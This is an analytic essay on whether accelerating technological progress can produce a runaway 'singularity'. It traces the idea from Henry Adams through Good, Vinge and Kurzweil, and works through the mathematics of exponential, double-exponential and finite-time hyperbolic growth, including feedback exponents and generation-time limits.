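# Does accelerating technological progress lead to a runaway point?

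## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Supporters of the accelerating-change argument hold that technology improves by a steady percentage every year, that each improvement helps people make the next one, and that the pace of change must therefore keep rising until nobody can follow or control it. Many of them call that supposed point the technological singularity. Versions of the idea go back at least to 1909. The best-known modern one comes from the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil.

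The argument has five steps:

1. Important measures of technology, such as the amount of computing that a dollar buys, have grown exponentially for a long time.
2. People use the gains to make further gains. Engineers, for instance, design new computers on the computers they already have.
3. The pace of progress itself therefore rises, without limit.
4. When one technology is exhausted, another takes over, so growth continues.
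5. Fast progress in one field carries over to the rest of life.

Step 1 is a matter of historical record and step 2 describes a mechanism. Only step 3 introduces the runaway. Step 4 responds to the objection that each particular technology eventually stops improving. Without step 5, a runaway in computer chips might leave farming and medicine much as they were. Someone can accept several of these steps and reject the rest. A person who believes steps 1 and 2 still needs a reason to believe step 3, because gains that feed further gains may produce only growth at a constant percentage rate.

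### Growth, and what "constant change" can mean

The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it rises per unit of time. Suppose $1,000 now buys a computer that performs 1,000 operations a second, and the speed that $1,000 buys doubles every two years. That speed has a doubling time of two years and a growth rate of about 41% a year. In twenty years it doubles ten times, to 1,024,000 operations a second. This growth is exponential because its rate stays constant, so every doubling takes the same time.

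The first two years of the example add 1,000 operations a second and the last two add 512,000. On an ordinary graph the line lies almost flat for years and then shoots up, which looks like a take-off even though the percentage growth rate is the same throughout. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as tall as the step from 10,000 to 100,000, and exponential growth makes a straight line. If the growth rate itself were rising, the line would bend upwards, so a supporter of step 3 has to find such a bend.

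People who predict that change will become "constant" may mean one of three things. They may mean only that change never pauses. A manufacturer who adds 1,000 operations a second to the same machine every year delivers an improvement every year, but the growth rate falls from 100% in the first year to 5% in the twentieth. They may mean that the percentage stays the same, as in the 41% example, where the doubling time is always two years. Or they may mean that the pace becomes unbounded, so that a doubling takes two years, later one year, later six months, and so on with no lower limit. Only an unbounded pace is a runaway, but people can easily mistake evidence for one of the weaker claims for evidence of a runaway.

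### Three senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" is just as ambiguous. In a survey in *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe the technological singularity broadly as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization, a description that doesn't specify the cause. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, which he named Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion.

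Accelerating Change is the sense closest to the five steps. Its core claim, in Yudkowsky's wording, is that technological change "feeds on itself, and therefore accelerates". The word "therefore" is the entire inference from step 2 to step 3. A longer list of meanings, in *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), has separate entries for exponential or faster growth and for technology that speeds the development of better technology.

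According to the Event Horizon claim, people today cannot predict what will happen past a certain point, perhaps because minds greater than theirs will be making the decisions. This is hard to reconcile with accelerating change, whose bolder supporters say that progress follows smooth curves and that forecasters can use them to predict the future.

An intelligence explosion is a process in which an intelligent machine designs a more intelligent one, which designs a better one still. It doesn't require a long exponential trend beforehand, and could in principle start after centuries of slow technological progress if somebody built the first such machine.

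Yudkowsky's three singularities differ from a finite-time singularity, which is the date at which a growth formula gives an infinite value. A forecaster can believe in any of the three without using a formula that has such a date.

### Henry Adams's phases

The American historian Henry Adams (1909), in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, tried to date the end of the process with a rule from physical chemistry. Water stays water until temperature and pressure reach a critical point, and then it turns to steam. Adams treated human thought as a substance of the same kind, with "attraction" in place of pressure and "acceleration" in place of temperature. He thought that every natural force people mastered strengthened the attraction of the others, and so hurried society towards its next critical point. This is an early form of step 2.

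He also wrote that, by any physical measure, the power at society's command was fully a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800, and had doubled ten times. That implies a doubling time of ten years, or growth of about 7% a year.

Steady 7% growth doesn't imply an end date, so Adams needed another rule. He took one from electricity, a "law of squares" by which the average motion of each phase is the square of the motion in the phase before. He then made the length of each phase, in years, the square root of the length of the one before. He started with a Mechanical Phase, which he dated from 1600, the age of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, to 1900. Squaring its 300 years gave him the length of the Religious Phase before it, and taking successive square roots gave him the lengths of the phases after it.

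| Phase | Length in years | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | about 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | about 4 | 1921 |

By this calculation, thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams allowed that the Mechanical Phase might last another hundred years. The next two phases, found by taking successive square roots, would then last 20 and about 4.5 years, and the end would fall around 2025.

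The arithmetic has two problems. First, the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so counting in months would give the Electric Phase five years instead of Adams's seventeen. Second, the series never ends. Repeated square roots shrink towards one but never pass it, so the four-year phase would be followed by phases of about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and then by endless others, each longer than a year. The process stops in 1921 only because Adams had no phase to put after the Ethereal.

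He offered the calculation "merely for the amusement of guessing" and left the proper formula to physicists. He was also unsure what would follow the last phase, which he thought might be a long stationary period of the kind the philosopher John Stuart Mill had foreseen, or human control of cosmic forces. Still, the essay already contains much of the later argument, including the idea that one source of power replaces another at a quickening pace.

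### From a curve to a machine

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it makes in human life. He wrote that this progress appeared to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

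The sentence is Ulam's report of a conversation with von Neumann, though people often quote it as von Neumann's prediction. Ulam gave no date, mechanism or data, and wrote only that progress appeared to be approaching a singularity. Mathematicians also use "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function does not approach any value, finite or infinite. If either man had that meaning in mind, it fits a failure of prediction better than growth to infinity.

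Three years earlier, von Neumann (1955) had published his own view in *Can We Survive Technology*. He wrote that technological evolution was still accelerating, but he worried that it was running out of space. He argued that human reaction times and habits fix how long most things take, so faster technology had mainly let people act over larger areas in the same time, and that expansion was running into the size of the earth. He expected the crisis to deepen by 1980 and said that nobody could tell how it would end. He was describing acceleration that meets a limit, which is quite different from step 3.

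In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued for a runaway point without relying on a growth curve. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

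Good used the argument to answer the scientist B. V. Bowden, who had asked on British television in 1962 why anyone would build a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

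That last estimate is a guess, and much of the argument depends on it. By definition, the machine could improve on human designs, but that doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If the improvements kept getting smaller or slower, there would be no explosion. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was closer about the method, expecting a very large artificial neural network that worked in parallel and could handle ordinary language.

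Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's argument with a trend in computer hardware. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Vinge added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and he based his date largely on the steady progress of hardware over the preceding decades.

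The curve supplies a date for the runaway, but the argument that a runaway will happen is separate. Vinge reasoned that when minds greater than human drive progress, it will go much faster and will include making still greater minds in still less time. His best support was an analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves a problem by trying out bodies in the world, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that simulated the world faster than humans do might outpace us by a similar margin. The analogy makes a large jump plausible, but it rests on one past case and doesn't show that a series of jumps would follow at shrinking intervals.

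Vinge called the event a singularity because our models of the world would no longer apply beyond it. He noted that von Neumann, in Ulam's account, seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge thought a singularity required superhuman minds. Without them, he wrote, there would be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

He also described how the runaway might fail to happen. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, which could put the hardware of the time as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) short of a brain, or machine minds might be impossible for some other reason. In either case, he thought, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. The argument would then fail at step 2, because the machines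 would have become very powerful without becoming useful enough in making their successors.

### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues for a runaway that doesn't depend on a particular kind of machine, as Good's and Vinge's do. He treats technology as the continuation of biological evolution and applies a single law to both. In any evolutionary process, he says, the more capable methods that come out of one stage help to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. He adds a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows.

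The essay contains all five steps. For step 1, Kurzweil offers a curve of computing power per dollar across the twentieth century, along with trends in DNA sequencing, communications and miniaturization. His two loops are steps 2 and 3. For step 4, he grants that any specific method follows an S-curve, growth that starts exponentially and then levels off at a ceiling, but he answers that a new method takes over as the old one nears its limit. For step 5, he claims that the law covers all of technology and that the singularity will come from many technological revolutions interacting at once.

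He also considers the standard objection that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He replies that the resources of an evolutionary process are its own growing order and the variety of its surroundings, and that both are relatively unbounded. He concedes that matter and energy can hold only so much intelligence, but says growth will not reach that limit until after the twenty-first century.

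Kurzweil claims that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that people would see a century of progress, at the 2001 pace, within 25 years, and about 20,000 years of it within the century. Both figures follow if we count each decade at the pace it reaches by its end. For the first, ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times make exactly 100. If the pace instead rises smoothly over each decade, the totals are about 67 years of progress in 25 years and 14,800 in the century. A larger difficulty is that the law is about the overall rate, and a "year of progress" across all of technology has no agreed measure, whereas anyone can check the growth rate of a transistor count or a price.

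Kurzweil describes the singularity as the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve, where technology will appear to grow at infinite speed. He says the growth rates will be extraordinarily large but still finite, with no mathematical rupture. He predicts a break instead in the ability of unenhanced humans to keep up.

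## Does steady exponential growth lead to a runaway point?

Steady exponential growth does not lead to a runaway point. It passes any given level eventually, but it never reaches infinity, and there is no date at which it takes off. A quantity that starts at A₀ and grows at a constant rate k reaches A₀e^(kt) after t years, where e is about 2.718, and this is finite for every t. Its doubling time never changes. To reach infinity, a quantity would need doubling times that shrink to zero, as the computer scientist Ed Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first of a series of blog posts from January 2018.

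Felten also wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that most measures of human output have grown faster than exponentially over the long run. His objection is about history and doesn't affect Felten's point about exponential growth.

### The missing knee

In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil puts the start of the curve's "nearly vertical" part at "the knee of the curve", beyond which slow growth turns explosive. But where a steady exponential curve appears to bend depends on how many years the graph covers. If a computer's speed doubles every two years, a twenty-year graph of that speed seems to have a knee. On a forty-year graph, the knee appears some twenty years later and the old steep stretch looks flat, because the speed in year 20 is only about a thousandth of the speed in year 40.

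Since e^(k(t+s)) equals e^(ks) times e^(kt), waiting s years multiplies the whole exponential curve by a constant, which has the same effect as relabelling the vertical axis. If a quantity doubles every two years, a graph drawn at any date will show that half of its height came in the last two years and about 97% in the last ten.

Kevin Kelly made this argument against Kurzweil in 2006, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, and reposted it twenty years later because he thought people were still under the same illusion. He added drawings by Philip Winston that extend an exponential curve ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that had looked vertical looks flat, and the new end of the curve looks vertical instead.

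Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded that mathematically "an exponential looks the same everywhere", but argued that the same multiple matters more at a higher level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, also an eightfold rise, and the consequences were far larger.

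That is a fair reply, but it changes the claim. The threshold is now the number of connected computers it takes to alter ordinary life. That number has to be established separately, because the growth curve only shows when it will be reached. Felten doubted that raw computing power has such a threshold. In his second post for Princeton CITP, he noted that computing power had grown roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades without changing the basic nature of human existence. He argued that people don't value computing for its own sake, and that each further doubling adds less to the things they do value, such as health. This is a judgement about the past, and a threshold could still lie ahead.

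In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis gives the knee a mathematical meaning, though not one that helps Kurzweil. He defines it as roughly the point where an S-curve starts to fall below the exponential it has been following. At a tenth of its ceiling, a standard S-curve is already 10% below that exponential and can grow only tenfold more. On this reading, a real knee shows that exponential growth is beginning to end. This assumes that the growth follows an S-curve.

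Much like Kelly, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve. Yet he opens the essay by announcing that the takeoff has started. A year later he was more definite, telling a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and "this is the moment", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

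A smooth exponential has no runaway point. Altman may mean that AI has reached a level of ability that matters, which would be Kurzweil's threshold again. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, disagreed with Altman, arguing that AI systems were not yet setting their own goals or sustaining themselves. The two men differ over what AI can do and which abilities count, and no growth curve could settle that. Altman's essay also raises the possibility that AI will let people do ten years of research in one. That would raise the growth rate, so progress would no longer follow the same exponential.

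### Twenty thousand years in a century

Exponential growth with no runaway point is enough to produce the 20,000 years of progress that Kurzweil predicted for one century. If the pace of progress doubles every decade, accumulated progress also doubles every decade, and its growth rate stays constant at about 7% a year.

If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the total progress over a century is finite, measured in years of progress at the starting rate. Counting each decade at its closing rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Assuming a smooth rise instead gives (10 / ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,760 years.

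The sum also gives the same result for any century. With the same doubling time, a forecaster in 1900 or 2100 could predict 14,760 years of progress over the following century, measured at the pace of the starting year. Each century brings 1,024 times the progress of the one before. Kurzweil presents nearly the same ratio, "almost a thousand times", as a fact about our own century.

On the smooth curve, the progress of the whole twentieth century equals 14.4 years of progress at the pace of 2000. (Kurzweil gives 25 years in one essay and about 20 in another; the closing-pace method gives 20.) All of earlier history adds almost nothing to that total. The decade after 2000 is also worth 14.4 years, so within ten years people would see as much progress as in the entire past. The same is true at every point on an exponential curve, so it doesn't show that a runaway point is near.

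The same goes for a comparison in the Long Now Foundation's *Escape velocity*, a summary of a talk by Kurzweil. It equates the next 90 years with 10,000 years of change and the next 100 with 20,000, so half the total falls in the final decade. With steady exponential growth at that rate, the last decade of any hundred-year period contains about half of the period's change.

One of Kurzweil's illustrations comes closer to suggesting an end date. In *Reinventing humanity*, he treats the twentieth century as 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, and says that the next 20 years' worth will take 14 years and the 20 after that only seven. If the times kept halving, they would add up to 28 years (14 + 7 + 3.5 + ...), and infinitely many blocks of progress would be finished by 2028. But the times don't keep halving when the pace doubles steadily every decade. Successive blocks then take about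 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. They shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit, so there is no end date.

### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil also offers a small mathematical model of the feedback, and it is worth following because it yields less than the prose around it. He starts with two assumptions:

1. V = C₁W. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers.
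2. W = C₂∫V dt. Knowledge accumulates over time, and the amount added at each moment is proportional to computing power.

The second line means that dW/dt = C₂V. Substituting the first gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. Knowledge therefore grows at the constant proportional rate C₁C₂, and computing power grows at the same rate. (Some knowledge must exist at the start, or W would stay at zero.) This is a complete feedback loop, in which better computers help people design better computers, and it produces steady exponential growth. Kurzweil says this too, and calls the result a "regular Moore's Law".

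He wanted a model with faster growth because he believed that the doubling time of computing power per dollar had fallen from three years early in the twentieth century to about one year by its end. He added a third quantity, N, the amount people spend on computation, and let it grow exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V, so dW/dt = C₁C₂NW. The growth rate of knowledge, C₁C₂N, then rises exponentially, so knowledge itself grows double exponentially.

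Kurzweil slips in solving the equation. The solution he prints has the form Ca × (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), and since a power of a power multiplies the exponents, that is just a constant raised to the power t². Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, where the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same percentage. The formula he fits to his data is a true double exponential, however. For the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, it reads 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11), and it gives these values:

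| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2050 | about 4 × 10^26 | 8 months |
| 2100 | about 2 × 10^58 | 4 months |

The doubling time halves roughly every 57 years. If the data follow the formula, this is the upward bend on a logarithmic graph that step 3 of the argument requires. But the formula gives a finite number for every year, so it has no finite-time singularity.

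The weak point of the model is N, spending on computing, because the double exponential depends on an assumption about N that the model doesn't explain. Kurzweil describes a loop in which people spend more on computing because it has become more cost-effective, but in his equations spending grows over time regardless of V. If spending stopped growing, the model would produce an ordinary exponential. If spending rose in proportion to V, as his description might suggest, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and growth would be hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a definite date.

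*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), cites a 2003 exchange about the mathematics between Kurzweil, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log A, where A is the level of technology, to equations that raise A to a power greater than one, because he wanted to avoid A becoming infinite in a finite time. "It is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world, he wrote.

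His preferred equation gives double exponential growth without making the growth rate depend explicitly on time. The growth rate of A is k log A, so if B = log A, then dB/dt = kB. B therefore grows exponentially, and A, which equals e^B, grows double exponentially. Ord arrived at the same equation independently and suggests how it might apply to AI research. If A is the number of AI researchers, each might contribute in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. Ord considers this a narrow case that duplicated work or a growing scarcity of good ideas could easily disrupt.

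A runaway to infinity requires a rising growth rate, but a rising growth rate doesn't guarantee one. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), the same kind of curve as Kurzweil's misprinted solution, and stays finite for ever, though many people would take those three months as the approach to a singularity.

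### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

It is much less clear what "exponential" means for machine ability than for a countable quantity such as calculations per dollar. Chess is the standard example. Elo ratings are defined so that a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64% of the available points in their games. Felten plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from the 1980s onwards and found a nearly straight line, rising about 50 points a year, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. He concluded that exponential inputs can yield merely linear progress.

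Some readers objected, correctly, that each Elo point multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed amount. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so gaining 50 points a year raises them by about a third each year and doubles them every two and a half years. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten granted that the Elo and odds scales give identical predictions, and that anybody can make a linear measure exponential by exponentiating it, or an exponential one linear by taking logarithms. He still thought Elo was the natural scale, partly because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that each span the same number of Elo points.

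Ord instead treats Elo as the logarithm of a more fundamental quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a reason not to rely too heavily on either scale. An engine's strength may keep rising by many orders of magnitude as it gets more computing power, but once it beats every human, further increases don't improve its results against humans.

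Felten wrote that if designing better machines is like chess, so that the rate of improvement grows only as the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time T will grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. But that result depends on the scale chosen to measure intelligence. The time each new machine takes to arrive is a better test of a feedback loop, because it doesn't depend on that scale.

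Percentage growth is also meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree, and the same holds for most scores of AI ability. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes a typical capability score as a scale with an arbitrary zero. Adding 100 to every score on such a scale changes every growth rate but not what the scale measures. The forum post argues that two popular graphs of AI progress, one nearly straight and the other curving upwards, are essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis.

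An infinite value is harder to remove by changing the scale of measurement. Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line and a double exponential into an exponential, but Ord notes that if a quantity becomes infinite by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale do remove the infinity, and Ord gives reliability as an example. Suppose a machine fails at 10 tasks in every 100, and engineers remove one of those failures each year. Its success rate rises in a straight line, from 90% to 91% to 92%. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 11.1 to 12.5, later reaches 50 and then 100, and becomes infinite in the tenth year. That is a singularity on a graph of tasks per failure, but the machine has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of task. Ord warns that the time horizon, a widely used measure of the length of task an AI system can complete,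 behaves somewhat like this.

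## What kind of feedback makes growth run away in finite time?

Growth runs away in finite time only if the feedback strengthens quickly enough as technology improves and takes less and less time to act. Most runaway models include only the first condition because they treat the feedback as instantaneous.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

The usual starting point is the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

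Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and p is the feedback exponent, which measures how strongly the level of technology drives its own growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). There are three cases:

- If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Technology keeps improving for ever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1/2, for example, A ends up growing as the square of time.
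- If p equals 1, the growth rate is always k, and growth is exponential.
- If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity at a definite date.

To find that date, note that a small rise dA takes a time of dA/(kA^p). Adding up these times all the way from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1))

The term kA₀^(p−1) is the starting growth rate, so t* is 1 divided by the product of that rate and p − 1. If A initially grows at 2% a year, it reaches infinity after 50 years when p = 2 and after 500 years when p = 1.1, but never when p = 1.

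| Year | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.1 | A if p = 2 | Growth rate if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2 | 4% |
| 45 | 2.46 | 2.57 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 2.81 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.72 | 2.87 | infinite | infinite |

After ten years, the curve that reaches infinity in year 50 is only about 2% above the exponential. The p = 1.1 curve is only 5% above the exponential after 49 years, and few real measurements of technology are accurate enough to detect a gap that small.

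With p = 2, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, and the infinite series of doublings takes 50 years in total. With p = 1.1, the first doubling takes 33.5 years and each later one takes about 7% less time than the one before, for a total of 500 years. With p = 1, every doubling takes 34.7 years, so the total time has no limit.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked through the same cases and was surprised that raising the exponent p from 1 to 2 produced an infinity. He found that the date of the infinity moves further into the future as p falls towards 1, but stays finite for any p above 1.

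That makes exponential growth a special case, since it requires p to be exactly 1. Ord notes that economists call this a knife-edge solution. A long exponential trend may therefore have a different explanation. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the feedback from technology to itself is too weak to sustain exponential growth, which continues only because the number of researchers keeps growing.

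The exponent p also matters more than the quantities forecasters usually argue about. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) assumes that human engineers improve AI exponentially until it matches them, after which AI does the engineering and p becomes 2. As an illustration, it measures AI by processor speed, which initially doubles every 18 months, and sets the human level at 100 times the speed of machines at the time. Machines reach the human level in about ten years, and their speed becomes infinite 2.2 years later. Raising the human level tenfold would add only about five years, but if p became 1.1 instead of 2, that last stage would take 22 years instead of 2.2.

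### Machines that speed up their successors

Suppose each doubling of computer speed takes researchers two years of work, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The times 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to four years, so computing speed would become infinite after four years.

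Yudkowsky made the argument in roughly this form in 1996. Hutter quotes him in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) and credits the underlying law to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Hutter adds that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would then break down through a huge acceleration rather than the slowdown most people expect.

This is the case p = 2. Even with researchers of fixed speed, computing speed would grow in proportion to itself, and faster researchers multiply that growth by the speed once more. (If the researchers sped up continuously, without waiting for each doubling to finish, infinity would come after about 2.9 years.)

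The model that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, actually published is less tidy, because it includes human researchers and the cost of machines. It has two equations:

1. dc/dt = Rx. Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. It grows as fast as money buys machines, so R is the rate of spending and x the computing power that a dollar buys, set to 1 at the start.
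2. d(ln x)/dt = ac. The growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. The constant a is about 0.173, which makes x double every four years as long as c stays at 1.

Together they give dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. Once c is large, the squared term dominates, so this too is feedback with p = 2. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1. At that value, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. The time rises to 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

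Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within the 11 years, but even that required computing costs to keep falling. Past declines had taken a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He wrote that the only basis for expecting the undiscovered ones was "a faith based on performance of the past". His runaway therefore needs step 4 of the argument to hold before step 3 can.

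In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) modeled a shift from people to computers as the source of new knowledge. Each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power V by a fixed factor. If people alone add to knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially. If computers alone add to it at a rate proportional to V, V grows hyperbolically, though part of the curve "might be mistaken for exponential". In the version he considered most realistic, people continue at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more. In suitable units, the growth rate of V is then 1 + V, where the 1 comes from people and the V from computers.

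The machines' contribution to growth is easy to miss for a long time. Suppose people alone would double computing power every two years. When machines contribute 1% as much as people do, growth is only 1% faster than it would be with people alone, yet the formula reaches infinity about 13 years later. When machines contribute as much as people do, the formula reaches infinity two years later.

Moravec considered the multiplying assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and he tried weaker ones. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, as in Kurzweil's first equation, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, because computers become both better and more numerous, growth again reaches infinity in finite time. In the mailing-list thread *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney (1999) disputed the model's other assumption, that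 knowledge grows in proportion to total computing power. He thought this could not continue, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. If Finney is right, p could fall to 1 or below, and nothing in the equations rules this out.

Moravec also found that a runaway in this model doesn't require speeds to grow exponentially, such as by doubling each time, as long as each generation arrives sufficiently faster than the last. Suppose each new generation of computers takes two years of work at the speed of the first. If the second generation is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast and so on, the generations take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, ... years. The total grows without limit, although very slowly, and a million generations would take about 29 years. If the speeds instead rise as 1, 4, 9, 16, ..., the generations take 2, 1/2, 2/9,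 1/8, ... years, and infinitely many of them fit into about 3.3 years.

### Fast enough for infinity

A power of A is a convenient way to describe feedback, but the real relationship could take any form. Ord therefore replaces kA^p with a general function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). The time needed for a small rise dA is dA/f(A), and the total time from A₀ to infinity is the integral

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

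If this integral converges, meaning that it is finite, A reaches infinity at that date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function must also stay above zero, because A would stop rising at any level where the function fell to zero.

When f(A) is a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. This isn't true of feedback in general. In Kurzweil's preferred equation, where f(A) = A log A, the growth rate rises without limit, but so slowly that the tenth doubling takes about a tenth as long as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as long. As with Moravec's slower series of computers, the sum of these times grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time.

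| Feedback f(A) | Time taken by the nth doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | always the same | exponential growth |
| A log A | shrinks roughly as 1/n | double exponential growth, no infinity |
| A(log A)² | shrinks roughly as 1/n² | infinity at a definite date |
| A^1.1 | about 7% less each time | infinity at a definite date |
| A² | half as long each time | infinity at a definite date |

Squaring the logarithm makes growth reach infinity in finite time again, so only a narrow range of functions lies between exponential growth and a finite-time singularity.

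The irregular timing of real improvements doesn't much affect the threshold. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) modelled improvements that arrive at random, at a rate that depends on a power of A. They proved that the process is certain to reach infinity in finite time if p is above 1 and never does otherwise. Randomness changes the date but not whether growth runs away, at least as long as every improvement is positive and independent of the others.

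### The time it takes to go round the loop

Every equation so far assumes that an improvement helps with the next one as soon as it appears. In practice, someone has to design and manufacture a chip, or train and deploy an AI model, before anyone can use it to make something better. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time.

A fixed generation time rules out a finite-time singularity, however strong the feedback is. If f(A) = A², A starts at 1 and the feedback acts continuously, A reaches infinity after one year. If the feedback acts once a year instead, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. The growth keeps accelerating, but A is finite at any given date because only a finite number of loops have taken place, each adding a finite amount. A generation time that varies but never drops below some minimum also rules out a finite-time singularity.

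Doubling times are therefore a poor guide to whether growth will reach infinity in finite time. In the last of those five years A doubled almost 11 times, and it will double far more often in later years. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but A never becomes infinite because each pass through the feedback loop still takes a year.

Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different model, in which research effort depends on the level of technology a fixed time earlier. Any fixed delay prevents A from becoming infinite in finite time and leaves roughly double exponential growth. With a three-month delay and a feedback strength they chose for illustration, A eventually squares about every 6.4 months. They caution that the proof covers only delayed feedback, so it doesn't apply to a system that also has an instantaneous channel.

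*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a related speed limit. If each improvement leads to a gain twice as large after a six-month development cycle, gains can at most double every six months. Adding researchers or computers brings growth closer to that limit, but growth can exceed it only if the cycle gets shorter.

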